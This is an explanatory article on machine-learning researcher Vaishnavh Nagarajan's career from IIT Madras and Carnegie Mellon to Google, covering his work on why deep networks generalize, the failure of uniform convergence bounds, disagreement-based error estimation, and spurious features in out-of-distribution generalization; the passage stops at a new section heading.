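# Vaishnavh Nagarajan: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to Google Research

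## Who is Vaishnavh Nagarajan, and how did he come to Google Research?

Vaishnavh Nagarajan is a research scientist at Google who works on machine learning. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2021, advised by J. Zico Kolter. He mostly studies why large neural networks perform well on data they weren't trained on, when they don't, and what language models fail to learn when they are trained to predict text one piece at a time. In both areas, he generally builds a problem small enough to understand completely, then shows that a standard theory or training method fails on it. On his homepage, he describes this as pursuing "minimal abstractions, insightful (counter)examples and simple results".

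### Some terms

A machine learning system learns its rules from examples. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), uses the example of a system that must tell whether a photograph shows a cat. The researcher gives the system training data, a set of photographs each labeled "cat" or "not cat". From these, the system produces a function that takes in the pixels of any photograph and returns an answer. The test data are other photographs from the same source that the system did not see during training. Generalization is how well the trained model does on such new examples, rather than on those it trained on. A model that labels its training photographs perfectly but guesses on all others has memorized its examples without learning anything useful about cats.

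In deep learning, the function is a neural network, a stack of layers that each transform the numbers they receive from the layer below. Adjustable numbers called parameters control every transformation. Training starts with random parameters and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the average error on the training data.

An overparameterized network has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. In his thesis, Nagarajan describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues showed this. They took a network that generalizes well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, gave every training image a random label, and trained the network again from the same starting point. It fit the random labels without error but did no better than chance on new images. The network had enough capacity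 to memorize the true labels too, yet what it learned from them carried over to new images. Older theory gave no reason to expect that, and Nagarajan spent most of his doctorate trying to explain it.

Language models learn from text, which they process as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_t$, a language model estimates $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, the probability of each possible next token. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model assigns a high probability to "sun" and a very low one to unrelated words. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Next-token prediction means both this way of producing text and training a model to do it.

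### From Madras to Pittsburgh

Nagarajan studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras from 2011 to 2015. He ranked 70th of about half a million candidates in the national entrance examination, according to his résumé from the end of his doctorate. His undergraduate thesis, with Balaraman Ravindran, was on "KWIK inverse reinforcement learning". Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. KWIK stands for "knows what it knows", a framework in which the learner must indicate when it cannot yet make an accurate prediction. Nagarajan credits Ravindran with introducing him to research, encouraging him to apply for doctorates, and showing him the theoretical problems that later drew him to learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve with a given amount of data.

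His first research internship was in the middle of this, in the summer of 2014, with Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California. The resulting paper, *Every team deserves a second chance*, showed that a machine learning model can predict whether a team of Go-playing programs will succeed or fail. He published it in 2015 with Tambe and Leandro Marcolino. Another paper that year, on learning decision trees, came out of Ravindran's circle, and his co-authors included Aditi Raghunathan, who shared a prize with him ten years later.

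Nagarajan began at Carnegie Mellon in the fall of 2015. His earliest papers there, written with Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Ellen Vitercik and Colin White, are pure learning theory. One is about how to choose the best algorithm for clustering and similar partitioning problems. He writes that a course taught by Balcan and Blum laid the foundation for all his research at the university. He began working on deep learning with his advisor, Kolter, who he says also made his theoretical interests "more mindful of practice". During their first collaboration they met almost every other day.

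Nagarajan and Kolter's first conference paper together, *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017), was about generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator that produces images, for example, and a discriminator that is trained to tell them from real ones. Because the two train at the same time and against each other, it isn't obvious that the process should ever settle. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, under certain conditions, networks that start close enough to an equilibrium move toward it.

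After that they turned to generalization. Two years of trying to explain it with the usual tools led them to doubt those tools. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which uniform convergence, the most popular technique for proving that a network will generalize, provably fails. Nagarajan's thesis followed in August 2021, with Kolter as committee chair and Andrej Risteski, Ameet Talwalkar and Nathan Srebro as members. Srebro had praised some of the work during a panel at a Princeton workshop in 2019.

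During his doctorate, he also collaborated with people other than his adviser. He worked with Talwalkar and Jeffrey Li on the theory of explaining a model's individual predictions, and with Kolter and Melrose Roderick on how a system can explore an unfamiliar environment safely. The last part of his thesis grew out of a project with Yiding Jiang, a fellow student in Kolter's laboratory. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues estimated a network's error on new data by training it twice and counting how often the two copies disagreed.

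### Three summers in industry, and the move to Google

Nagarajan spent the summer of 2018 at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where Colin Raffel and Ian Goodfellow hosted him. Goodfellow had introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) four years earlier. Nagarajan studied why GANs do not memorize their training data, although one might expect them to, and looked for ways to make their output more varied.

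In 2019 he went to the Bosch Center for AI in Germany, where he and David Reeb developed generalization guarantees for a simple class of models, using methods that avoid the limits he and Kolter had just found.

The 2020 internship seems to have mattered most for Nagarajan's later career. He worked remotely with Behnam Neyshabur as his host, and his résumé lists the internship under Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects. Nagarajan had first written to Neyshabur out of the blue in the fourth year of his doctorate, expecting no answer, and they met for lunch at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. During the internship, they studied why models fail when the data they are used on differ from their training data. The resulting paper, written with Anders Andreassen, shows that such failures occur even in very easy tasks. In his thesis, Nagarajan writes that Neyshabur introduced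 him to problems that shaped his interests "beyond this thesis", spent a great deal of time on his career, and is the main reason he feels at home among deep learning theorists.

That same year he gave invited talks on his main result, about uniform convergence, at Google Brain in Mountain View, to Google Research's learning theory group in New York, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. By the time he graduated, he had also spent two summers with Google researchers.

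The Org's *Vaishnavh Nagarajan*, an entry in a commercial directory of company staff, dates his employment at Google from October 2021. Such a directory is weak evidence for a date, but this one is consistent with his other records. It falls two months after his thesis, and the version of the disagreement paper that Jiang and Nagarajan published in 2022 already lists his affiliation as Google Research.

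Sources disagree about which city Nagarajan works in. His homepage, last updated in December 2025, lists him as a research scientist at Google in San Francisco. The Org lists him in New York. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also appears to place him there, with the affiliation "Google Research, NY, USA". But that single line covers all three of the paper's Google authors and may describe the team's location rather than each member's. His homepage is the better source, though it is a year old and he warns readers that he sometimes forgets to change the date on it.

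### Whom he works with at Google

Sanjiv Kumar is Nagarajan's most regular collaborator at Google. ML Anthology's bibliography of Nagarajan's papers, *Nagarajan, Vaishnavh*, lists four distinct papers from 2023 and 2024 that he wrote with Kumar. Aditya Menon is a co-author of all four, and Ankit Singh Rawat of three. Two of the papers are about what image classifiers memorize and how to use it. A third is about distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", and examines how students differ from their teachers.

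The fourth involved Sachin Goyal, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student whom Nagarajan hosted as an intern at Google. They trained language models with "pause tokens", blank tokens that give the model extra computation before it answers.

As with Goyal, doctoral students from outside Google are first or joint first authors of much of Nagarajan's work since 2021, and most of them come from Carnegie Mellon. An exception is Gregor Bachmann of ETH Zürich, who was equal first author with Nagarajan of *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which describes a simple planning puzzle that models trained in the ordinary way cannot learn. Chen Henry Wu of Carnegie Mellon and Nagarajan were joint first authors of a 2025 study of creativity in language models, which they wrote with Charles Ding and Raghunathan. Shahriar Noroozizadeh, another Carnegie Mellon student and Google intern, led the 2026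 paper on how models store facts, written with Nagarajan, Kumar and Elan Rosenfeld.

### Awards

Two of these papers won prizes. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, gave Nagarajan and Kolter its Outstanding New Directions Paper Award for the uniform convergence paper. AIhub's *NeurIPS outstanding paper awards* (2020) lists no other paper under that award, and the conference accepted about 1,400 papers that year, according to Nagarajan's résumé. The meta-review published by NeurIPS (2019) says the paper first received two strong reviews and one very negative one. The official in charge then brought in another reviewer, who read the paper thoroughly and agreed with the two strong reviews.

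Nagarajan won his second prize in 2025, when ICML named the creativity paper, *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, one of six Outstanding Papers. ICML also selected it for an oral presentation (a talk as well as a poster). Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) lists it among the company's papers. The GAN paper had also been an oral, at NeurIPS in 2017. Nagarajan puts the share of submissions selected for orals that year at 1.2%.

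His homepage also lists a spotlight, a distinction just below an oral, for the disagreement paper at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The biography at the top of the page dates the spotlight to ICLR 2021, but 2022 is correct. ICLR's site has the paper in its 2022 program, under the slightly longer title *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, and *ICLR2022 OpenReviewData*, a table of that year's decisions, lists it as a spotlight with a score of 8 from each of its four reviewers.

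### Opinions on research

In *Research philosophy* (2025), a short statement on his site, Nagarajan calls awards, citations, talk invitations and the like "utterly meaningless" to him at this point in his field. He writes that the only validation that counts is someone building on his work or enjoying reading it. In a footnote, he admits that this is hypocritical, since the same site lists his awards.

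In the statement, he also says that researchers should publish much less. He estimates that over ten years he has averaged about one paper a year as lead contributor or mentor, and roughly one more as a middle author. He wishes the first number were lower. The bibliography roughly matches his estimate, with 23 entries from 2015 to 2025, or 18 without the workshop papers and one student abstract.

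Nagarajan describes peer review as a form of taxation, in which people who publish more owe more reviews, and good ones. He thinks the system is failing partly because people publish more without meeting that obligation. He reviewed for six NeurIPS conferences between 2018 and 2024 and was an area chair, who oversees other reviewers, for three conferences in 2025.

Some of these ideals are easier to live by with a permanent post and two prizes. A student who needs a job in a field where the number of papers matters takes a real risk by writing fewer. Nagarajan addresses the statement to junior researchers who hold such ideals and have suffered for it, and he mostly offers them moral support. He also describes how he works. He reports that each paper or talk takes him two or three attempts to present clearly, and that he enjoys tracing earlier research on a question. He considers short posts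 on Twitter a terrible way to spread science, though he still posts there.

His other theme is the history of science. In *Why you should read the history of science*, he recalls that *Longitude*, Dava Sobel's short book on the invention of a clock accurate enough to navigate by, calmed his nerves as a doctoral student more than anything else had. In a revised version, *Why PhD students should read the history of science*, he argues that such histories show scientists failing often, established figures ignoring or humiliating obscure ones, and credit going to the wrong people. Students who have seen this repeatedly, he argues, are less likely to take a rejection personally when it is mostly noise. His favorite lesson is not to be intimidated by people who present their subjective opinions as objective truth. He regards failure and subjectivity as part of science itself, and the rest as faults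 of the present system that he does not want to excuse.

Learning this from popular books has a weakness, because they favor feuds and neglected geniuses. Few books cover ideas that were rightly dismissed, so a reader could become too sure of his own ideas. Nagarajan does ask only for "a measured conviction", and his reading list includes drier books, such as Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, about how people came to measure heat. He also notes that science and politics have long influenced each other, at times with devastating and unequal harm, but sets that aside as a separate subject. His homepage and essays contain no statement on AI risk or AI governance.

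## What did his doctoral work show about why deep networks generalize?

Nagarajan's thesis asks why deep networks do well on new data although they are overparameterized, fit their training data perfectly, and have nothing in their training that explicitly keeps them simple. For a network with $p$ parameters and $m$ training examples, a standard generalization bound reads

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{p/m}\right)$$

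with high probability, where $O$ hides a constant. Once $p$ exceeds $m$, the bound allows an error of 100% and so carries no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. The traditional advice was to use few parameters, to penalize large ones, or to stop training before the fit is perfect. Yet deep networks can generalize well when practitioners ignore all of this, and larger ones tend to do better still.

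Counting a network's mistakes on labeled examples set aside from training is an easy way to estimate its test error accurately, but Nagarajan points out that this doesn't explain why the network does well. For most of the thesis he follows the rule that an explanation may use only information available in training, and he questions the rule only at the end.

### First attempts

The 2017 proof that GAN training is locally stable came before his work on generalization and answered a different question. The proof was hard because the game between the two networks isn't convex-concave, and convergence is much easier to prove for games that are. Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that the Wasserstein GAN, then a new variant, can circle an equilibrium forever, and they proposed an extra term in the updates that makes both it and the original GAN locally stable.

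Nagarajan and Kolter began their work on generalization with the idea that gradient descent might reach only a small part of what an overparameterized network could represent. A generalization bound could then count only that part. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019), first presented at a 2017 workshop, proposed measuring how far the parameters move from their random starting values. They trained networks of different widths (numbers of units per layer) on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The distance mostly stayed flat or fell as the networks got wider. It rose when they randomized more of the labels, so memorizing seems to require moving the parameters farther.

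Many earlier bounds had used the distance from the origin, where all parameters are zero. That distance grows with the square root of the width even before training, because wider networks have random starting points farther from the origin. A bound that ignores the starting point therefore penalizes width unnecessarily. For networks without nonlinear units, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the models within a given distance of the starting point have a complexity that does not depend on width. They left open whether the same holds for networks with nonlinear units. They also found that the distance from the starting point grows with the number of training examples, at a rate between $m^{0.25}$ and $m^{0.4}$, which became a problem later.

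Their next attempt used PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to a randomized model. The theorist fixes a distribution $P$ over parameters before seeing any data. After training, one adds random noise to the learned parameters, which gives a second distribution $Q$. With high probability,

$$\text{test error of } Q \le \text{training error of } Q + \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/m}\right)$$

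where KL measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$, and $\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithmic factors. If $P$ is centered on the starting parameters, KL grows with the squared distance traveled and shrinks as the noise gets larger. A network that tolerates a lot of noise thus gets a better bound.

The bound covers the noisy network, but people use the one without noise. In *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) extended the bound to the network without noise. They listed conditions on a network's internal values that make it tolerate noise on a given input, and assumed that the trained network meets these conditions on the training data. They then showed, one condition at a time, that the same conditions hold on most new inputs. The bound carries over because the noise hardly changes the network's output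 on either kind of data.

In experiments with narrow networks on MNIST, their bound grew by a factor of about 1.57 with each added layer, compared with 2.15 for earlier bounds. It was still orders of magnitude larger than those bounds in shallower networks, and became smaller than them only at a depth of 28. The bound was so large because of a single term, which grows as the smallest input to any hidden unit approaches zero. In a real network, a few of these inputs are always tiny.

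### Bounds that get worse with more data

By 2019 there were many such bounds, most of them based on the sizes of the weights or their distance from their initial values. In the uniform convergence paper that won the NeurIPS award, Nagarajan and Kolter checked these bounds against the basic fact that more training data improves generalization. They trained networks on MNIST until 99% of the training examples were classified correctly by a wide margin, and compared the test error with two leading bounds as the number of training examples, $m$, grew.

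| Network and training | Test error changes as | Bounds change as |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024, one example per update | $m^{-0.43}$ | $m^{0.68}$ |
| Same, but 32 examples per update | $m^{-0.44}$ | $m^{-0.23}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $m^{-0.35}$ | $m^{-0.066}$ |

In the first row, the bounds rise as the data set grows, while the error falls. The weights move farther when trained on more data, and this outweighs the $\sqrt{m}$ in the denominator. That row comes from updating on one example at a time, which is an unusually noisy way to train. With batches of 32, the bounds fall as the data set grows, but too slowly. A better choice of norm might have fixed that, but Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was the technique all these bounds share.

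### Uniform convergence and its tightest form

If a model $h$ is chosen before a random training set $S$ is drawn, its error $\hat{L}_S(h)$ on $S$ is an average over independent examples, so it will probably be close to the model's true error $L(h)$. This argument fails for a trained model, because training used $S$ to pick the model.

Uniform convergence gets around the problem by requiring the two errors to be close for every model in a set $\mathcal{H}$ at once. The bound is the smallest $\epsilon_{\text{unif}}$ for which

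$$\Pr_{S}\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left|L(h) - \hat{L}_S(h)\right| \le \epsilon_{\text{unif}}(m,\delta)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\sup$ is the largest gap over the set and $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. Whatever model training picks from $\mathcal{H}$, its gap is then at most $\epsilon_{\text{unif}}$.

If $\mathcal{H}$ contains everything a large network could compute, the bound is vacuous, as the random-label experiment had made clear. The usual response was to shrink $\mathcal{H}$ to models that gradient descent might plausibly find. Nagarajan and Kolter took this as far as it can go. Choose a collection $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ of training sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $\mathcal{H}_\delta$ contain only the models $h_S$ that the algorithm produces from those sets. The tightest bound, $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$, is the smallest value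 for which some such collection satisfies

$$\sup_{S \in \mathcal{S}_\delta}\ \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}_\delta} \left|L(h) - \hat{L}_S(h)\right| \le \epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}(m,\delta)$$

Removing any more models would leave out some that the algorithm outputs. If even this bound is vacuous, no better choice of norm can help. But the formula still compares every model with every data set in the collection, including sets that model was not trained on.

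### The linear counterexample

The example needs no deep network. Each input has two parts, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The first part is the signal, $x_1 = 2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The second part is pure noise: $N$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $32/N$, where $N$ is much larger than $m$. The model computes $h(x) = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$ and predicts the sign of the result. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step for each example, which gives

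$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, x_{2,i}$$

So $w_1$ has learned the correct rule, and $w_2$ is the sum of each training example's noise multiplied by its label.

The score $y\,h(x)$ is positive when the model is right. The signal always contributes $2mu \cdot 2u = 4m\|u\|^2 = 4$. On a new input, the noise is almost perpendicular to $w_2$, as random vectors in many dimensions usually are, so it adds almost nothing. The score is about 4, and the model is right. On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which adds its squared length, about 32. This brings the score to about 36, so the model is right here too.

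Now take the training set $S$ and reverse the sign of the noise in every example, but keep the signals and labels. Call the result $S'$. The example's own noise now counts against it, and the score is about $4 - 32 = -28$. The model gets every example in $S'$ wrong. (The proof in the thesis works with 8 where the stated variance gives 32, so its scores are at least 10 on $S$ and at most $-2$ on $S'$. The signs are the same.)

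$S'$ can't be dismissed as a freak data set and put in the excluded fraction $\delta$, because Gaussian noise is symmetric, which makes $S'$ exactly as likely as $S$. Each model also has its own bad data set, but the definition allows only one excluded fraction for all models together.

The rest of the proof is counting. Take any collection $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ and draw $S$ at random. With probability at most $\delta$, $S$ falls outside the collection. The same limit applies to $S'$, since it has the same distribution. The test error of $h_S$ exceeds a small $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, and $h_S$ gets some of $S'$ right with probability at most $2\delta/3$. These add up to less than $4\delta$, so if $\delta$ is below $1/4$, at least one $S$ avoids all four. For that $S$,

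$$\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}(m,\delta) \ \ge\ \left|L(h_S) - \hat{L}_{S'}(h_S)\right| \ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

The test error is at most $\epsilon$, but even the best possible uniform convergence bound is at least $1-\epsilon$. The proof requires $N$ to exceed $m$ by a logarithmic factor, so the model has to be overparameterized. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved the result for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, where the number of noisy dimensions only has to grow logarithmically with $m$.

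They acknowledge a gap in their argument. The model's error on $S'$ is much higher than its true error, whereas the danger in practice is a model whose error on its data is lower than its true error. The counterexample would not apply to a bound that limited only the dangerous direction. They answer that existing techniques limit both directions, and show that this includes the two main ways of turning PAC-Bayesian bounds into bounds on ordinary networks. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

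### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained an ordinary network on a task with no convenient dimensions for hiding noise, since a skeptic could object to those in the linear example. The inputs are points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. Gilmer and colleagues introduced this task in 2018 to study small changes to an input that fool a classifier. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 points.

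The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$, so the network generalized. To build the bad data set, they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label. The new set has the same distribution as the old one because points are spread evenly over both spheres. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points. Plots show the decision boundary bending around each training point just far enough to misclassify the nearest points on the other sphere.

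The effect depends on the gap between the spheres. With an outer radius of 2, the network classifies the moved points perfectly and the argument no longer applies. Nagarajan offers a reason, which he calls "very" informal, to think that a weaker version would still hold. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the problem, but not how common the problem is on real data such as photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter could only conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple at large scale, which is why they generalize, but that also have tiny fluctuations that ruin uniform convergence.

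### Replies

This result doesn't contradict the classic theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for a classification problem to be learnable, as the thesis and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) both explain. Learnability means that some method succeeds on every possible distribution of data. An algorithm can do well on one favorable distribution even if no method succeeds on all of them, and this is the situation with deep networks.

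Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) accept that a trained model can generalize without belonging to any fixed set of models that has a tight two-sided bound. They propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a better-behaved model close to the trained one, and using the surrogate's error to bound the trained model's. They obtain good bounds this way in examples where the trained model fits its data perfectly and direct uniform convergence fails.

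In the linear example, setting $w_2$ to zero leaves a surrogate model with few parameters, a small error, and a good uniform convergence bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had noticed this, but objected that such a bound "would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes well." Negrea and colleagues have a fair answer, which is that if the two models agree on nearly all new inputs, a bound on one is nearly a bound on the other. This reply doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns bounds applied directly to the trained model. But the broader suggestion that the field should move beyond uniform convergence looks weaker, because uniform convergence, applied to a surrogate, can still provide most of the bound. Finding a surrogate is harder in a real network, because it isn't clear which weights hold the noise, as it is in the linear example.

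In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson rejects the premise that deep networks generalize in a way unique to them. Nagarajan already concedes part of this in his thesis, where he notes that the same puzzle arises for boosting (which combines many weak models), kernel methods and even linear regression, and that researchers had raised it in the 1990s. His counterexample doesn't depend on deep networks being special either, since its main case is a linear model trained in one pass. Wilson's position is more about how much of a mystery was left to solve than about whether the proof is right.

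### Estimating error by disagreement

After two chapters on what doesn't work, the thesis turns from explaining test error to predicting it. It starts from a 2020 observation by Nakkiran and Bansal, who trained two networks, each with test error $\epsilon$, on separate data sets and counted how often they gave different answers on new inputs. This disagreement rate could range from 0, if both networks made the same mistakes, to $2\epsilon$, if they never erred on the same input. In practice it was close to $\epsilon$.

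Jiang and colleagues, among them Nagarajan, Christina Baek and Kolter, found that this still holds when both networks train on the same data. The two runs need only differ in their random starting parameters or in the order of the examples. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the disagreement rate stayed close to the test error, although networks trained on identical examples might be expected to agree far more often. It also followed small changes in the error as the researchers varied the width of the network, the learning rate and other settings. This is useful because counting disagreements takes no labels, and training on the same data removes the need for a second labeled training set.

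Their explanation is calibration. When the same network is trained many times, some share of the runs predicts each class for a given input. This collection of runs, the ensemble, is calibrated if those shares match how often each class is correct. For example, among inputs where 80% of runs predict class 1, class 1 is correct 80% of the time.

Suppose there are two classes, and consider inputs for which 80% of runs predict class 1 and class 1 is correct 80% of the time. Two random runs disagree if one predicts class 1 and the other class 2, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. A single random run is wrong if it predicts class 1 when the answer is class 2 ($0.8 \times 0.2$) or class 2 when the answer is class 1 ($0.2 \times 0.8$), so its probability of error is also 0.32. The two probabilities match for any other share too, so averaging over all inputs makes expected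 disagreement equal to expected error. Individual runs can be overconfident to any degree, since only the ensemble has to be calibrated.

If the ensemble is not calibrated, the equality no longer holds. Say 80% of runs still predict class 1, but class 1 is correct only 60% of the time. The disagreement is still 32%, but the error is now $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in their reproduction, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a user most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on a new data set also requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They give shorter proofs and consider the theory straightforward when stated in terms of probabilities.

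The theorem is still true and the experimental pattern remains, but the theorem can't guarantee that an estimate will be accurate on unfamiliar data. Nagarajan says much the same in his thesis, where the guarantee holds only if one knows in advance that the ensemble is well calibrated. His experiments included PACS, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in different visual styles. When networks trained on one style were tested on another, disagreement matched the error in only some cases.

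## Why can a model fit its training data and still learn the wrong rule?

Testing a model on an unfamiliar style of image measures its out-of-distribution generalization, which is how well it performs on data from a different source or mixture than its training data. Models often perform badly on such data, and Nagarajan studied why during his 2020 internship.

In the standard example, most training photographs of cows have grass in the background, and most photographs of camels have sand. The background is a spurious feature, a cue that matches the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A classifier trained on these photographs may mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

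One existing explanation for why classifiers rely on the background was that the animal's shape doesn't always determine the label, so the background adds useful information. Another was that the background is simpler to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for a cause that remains when neither explanation applies. In their tasks, a simple linear rule based on shape predicts every label, while the background predicts only most of them. They also ruled out more complicated causes, such as a change in the animals themselves between training and testing, and found that classifiers still used the background.

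### Geometric skew

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $x_{\text{sp}}$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. A linear classifier adds up the evidence from shape and background,

$$h(x) = w_{\text{inv}}\, x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}\, x_{\text{sp}}$$

and answers "cow" if the result is positive. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights for which $y\,h(x) \ge 1$ on every training example. Gradient descent approaches it if training runs long enough.

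Suppose first that every cow has shape $+1$ and every camel has shape $-1$. The usual photographs require $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$, and the exceptions, such as cows on sand, require $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$. The smallest solution is $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$, so the classifier ignores the background however rare the exceptions are, as long as there are some. This makes the failures on real images puzzling.

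Real animals vary, though. Say that a few are hard to recognize and have a shape value of only $\pm 0.2$. Because they are rare, the large group of usual photographs will probably include some, and the small group of exceptions may have none. The conditions are now

$$0.2\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$$

Using shape alone would take $w_{\text{inv}} = 5$. Using the background as well allows smaller weights, and the smallest solution is $w_{\text{inv}} = 5/3$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 2/3$. A hard cow on sand then scores $0.2 \times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, so the classifier labels it a camel, although shape alone would have classified every animal correctly.

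Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to classify all the training examples by shape alone, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed for the exceptions only. In simplified form, their theorem is

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1$$

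The upper limit on $w_{\text{sp}}$ is easy to derive. On the exceptions, the background lowers the score by $w_{\text{sp}}$, so shape has to contribute at least $1 + w_{\text{sp}}$, which takes weights of size at least $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\min}\|$. But the classifier never needs weights larger than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, since it can always use shape alone. In the example, the ratio $\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is 1/5, so the limits are about 0.11 and 4, and the true value is 0.67. These limits are loose, but they are informative at the extremes. If very small weights are enough to fit the exceptions, $w_{\text{sp}}$ must be close to 1, and reversing the background can take an example's score from $+1$ to $-1$. It must be zero if fitting the exceptions takes weights as large as fitting the whole data set does.

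The argument depends on the premise that larger data sets need larger weights. Nagarajan and Kolter had seen this in their work on generalization, where it made their bounds worse. Here the three researchers measured it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took it as given. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more rare, hard examples, but they don't prove it.

### Statistical skew

The second cause appears even in the easy case where every animal has shape $\pm 1$. Let $p$ be the share of photographs with the usual background. With the exponential loss, a standard penalty that shrinks as the score improves, training minimizes

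$$e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}\left[\,p\,e^{-w_{\text{sp}}} + (1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{sp}}}\right]$$

Starting from zero, the first step of gradient descent moves $w_{\text{inv}}$ in proportion to 1 and $w_{\text{sp}}$ in proportion to $2p - 1$. If 90% of the photographs have the usual background, the background weight therefore grows 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight at first. Solving the equations for infinitely small steps gives, at time $t$,

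$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$$

The background weight levels off at $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and never shrinks. Its share of the score falls only because the shape weight keeps growing, as $\ln t$. For $p = 0.9$, the ratio of background weight to shape weight is 0.26 at $t = 100$, 0.13 at $t = 10{,}000$ and still 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. It approaches zero only in the limit of infinite training time.

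The leftover weight causes no mistakes in this tiny example because shape always outweighs it. It does cause mistakes when the animals are harder to recognize, or when the background is stronger in testing than in training.

### Tests on images

Any real data set is likely to have both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues had to separate them. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same and only the statistical skew changes. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10.

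In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers added a colored line to each image. In half of the training images, the line's color matched the class. When the colors no longer matched the classes in testing, the accuracy of a ResNet (a common type of image network) fell by 10% or more. The researchers attribute this drop to geometric skew, though their argument is informal for networks with many layers.

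One of their experiments has no visible spurious feature. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green without regard to the label, with about 20 green images among 18,000 in the training set. On all-green test images, accuracy fell by 20% or more. The blue images had 95% of their brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and the green images had the reverse. Adding the two channels gives the original picture for both. Subtracting green from blue also gives a usable picture for the blue images, but a negative for the green ones. A classifier that uses the difference as well as the sum does well on nearly all the training data but fails when every image is green. Raising the share of green training images to 10% reduced the drop in accuracy.

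The proofs cover linear classifiers on easy tasks and show that removing both skews prevents the failure in those cases. Nagarajan and his co-authors expect harder tasks to have additional causes of failure, and they doubt that one remedy will work for all of them.

### Errors in writing and errors in learning

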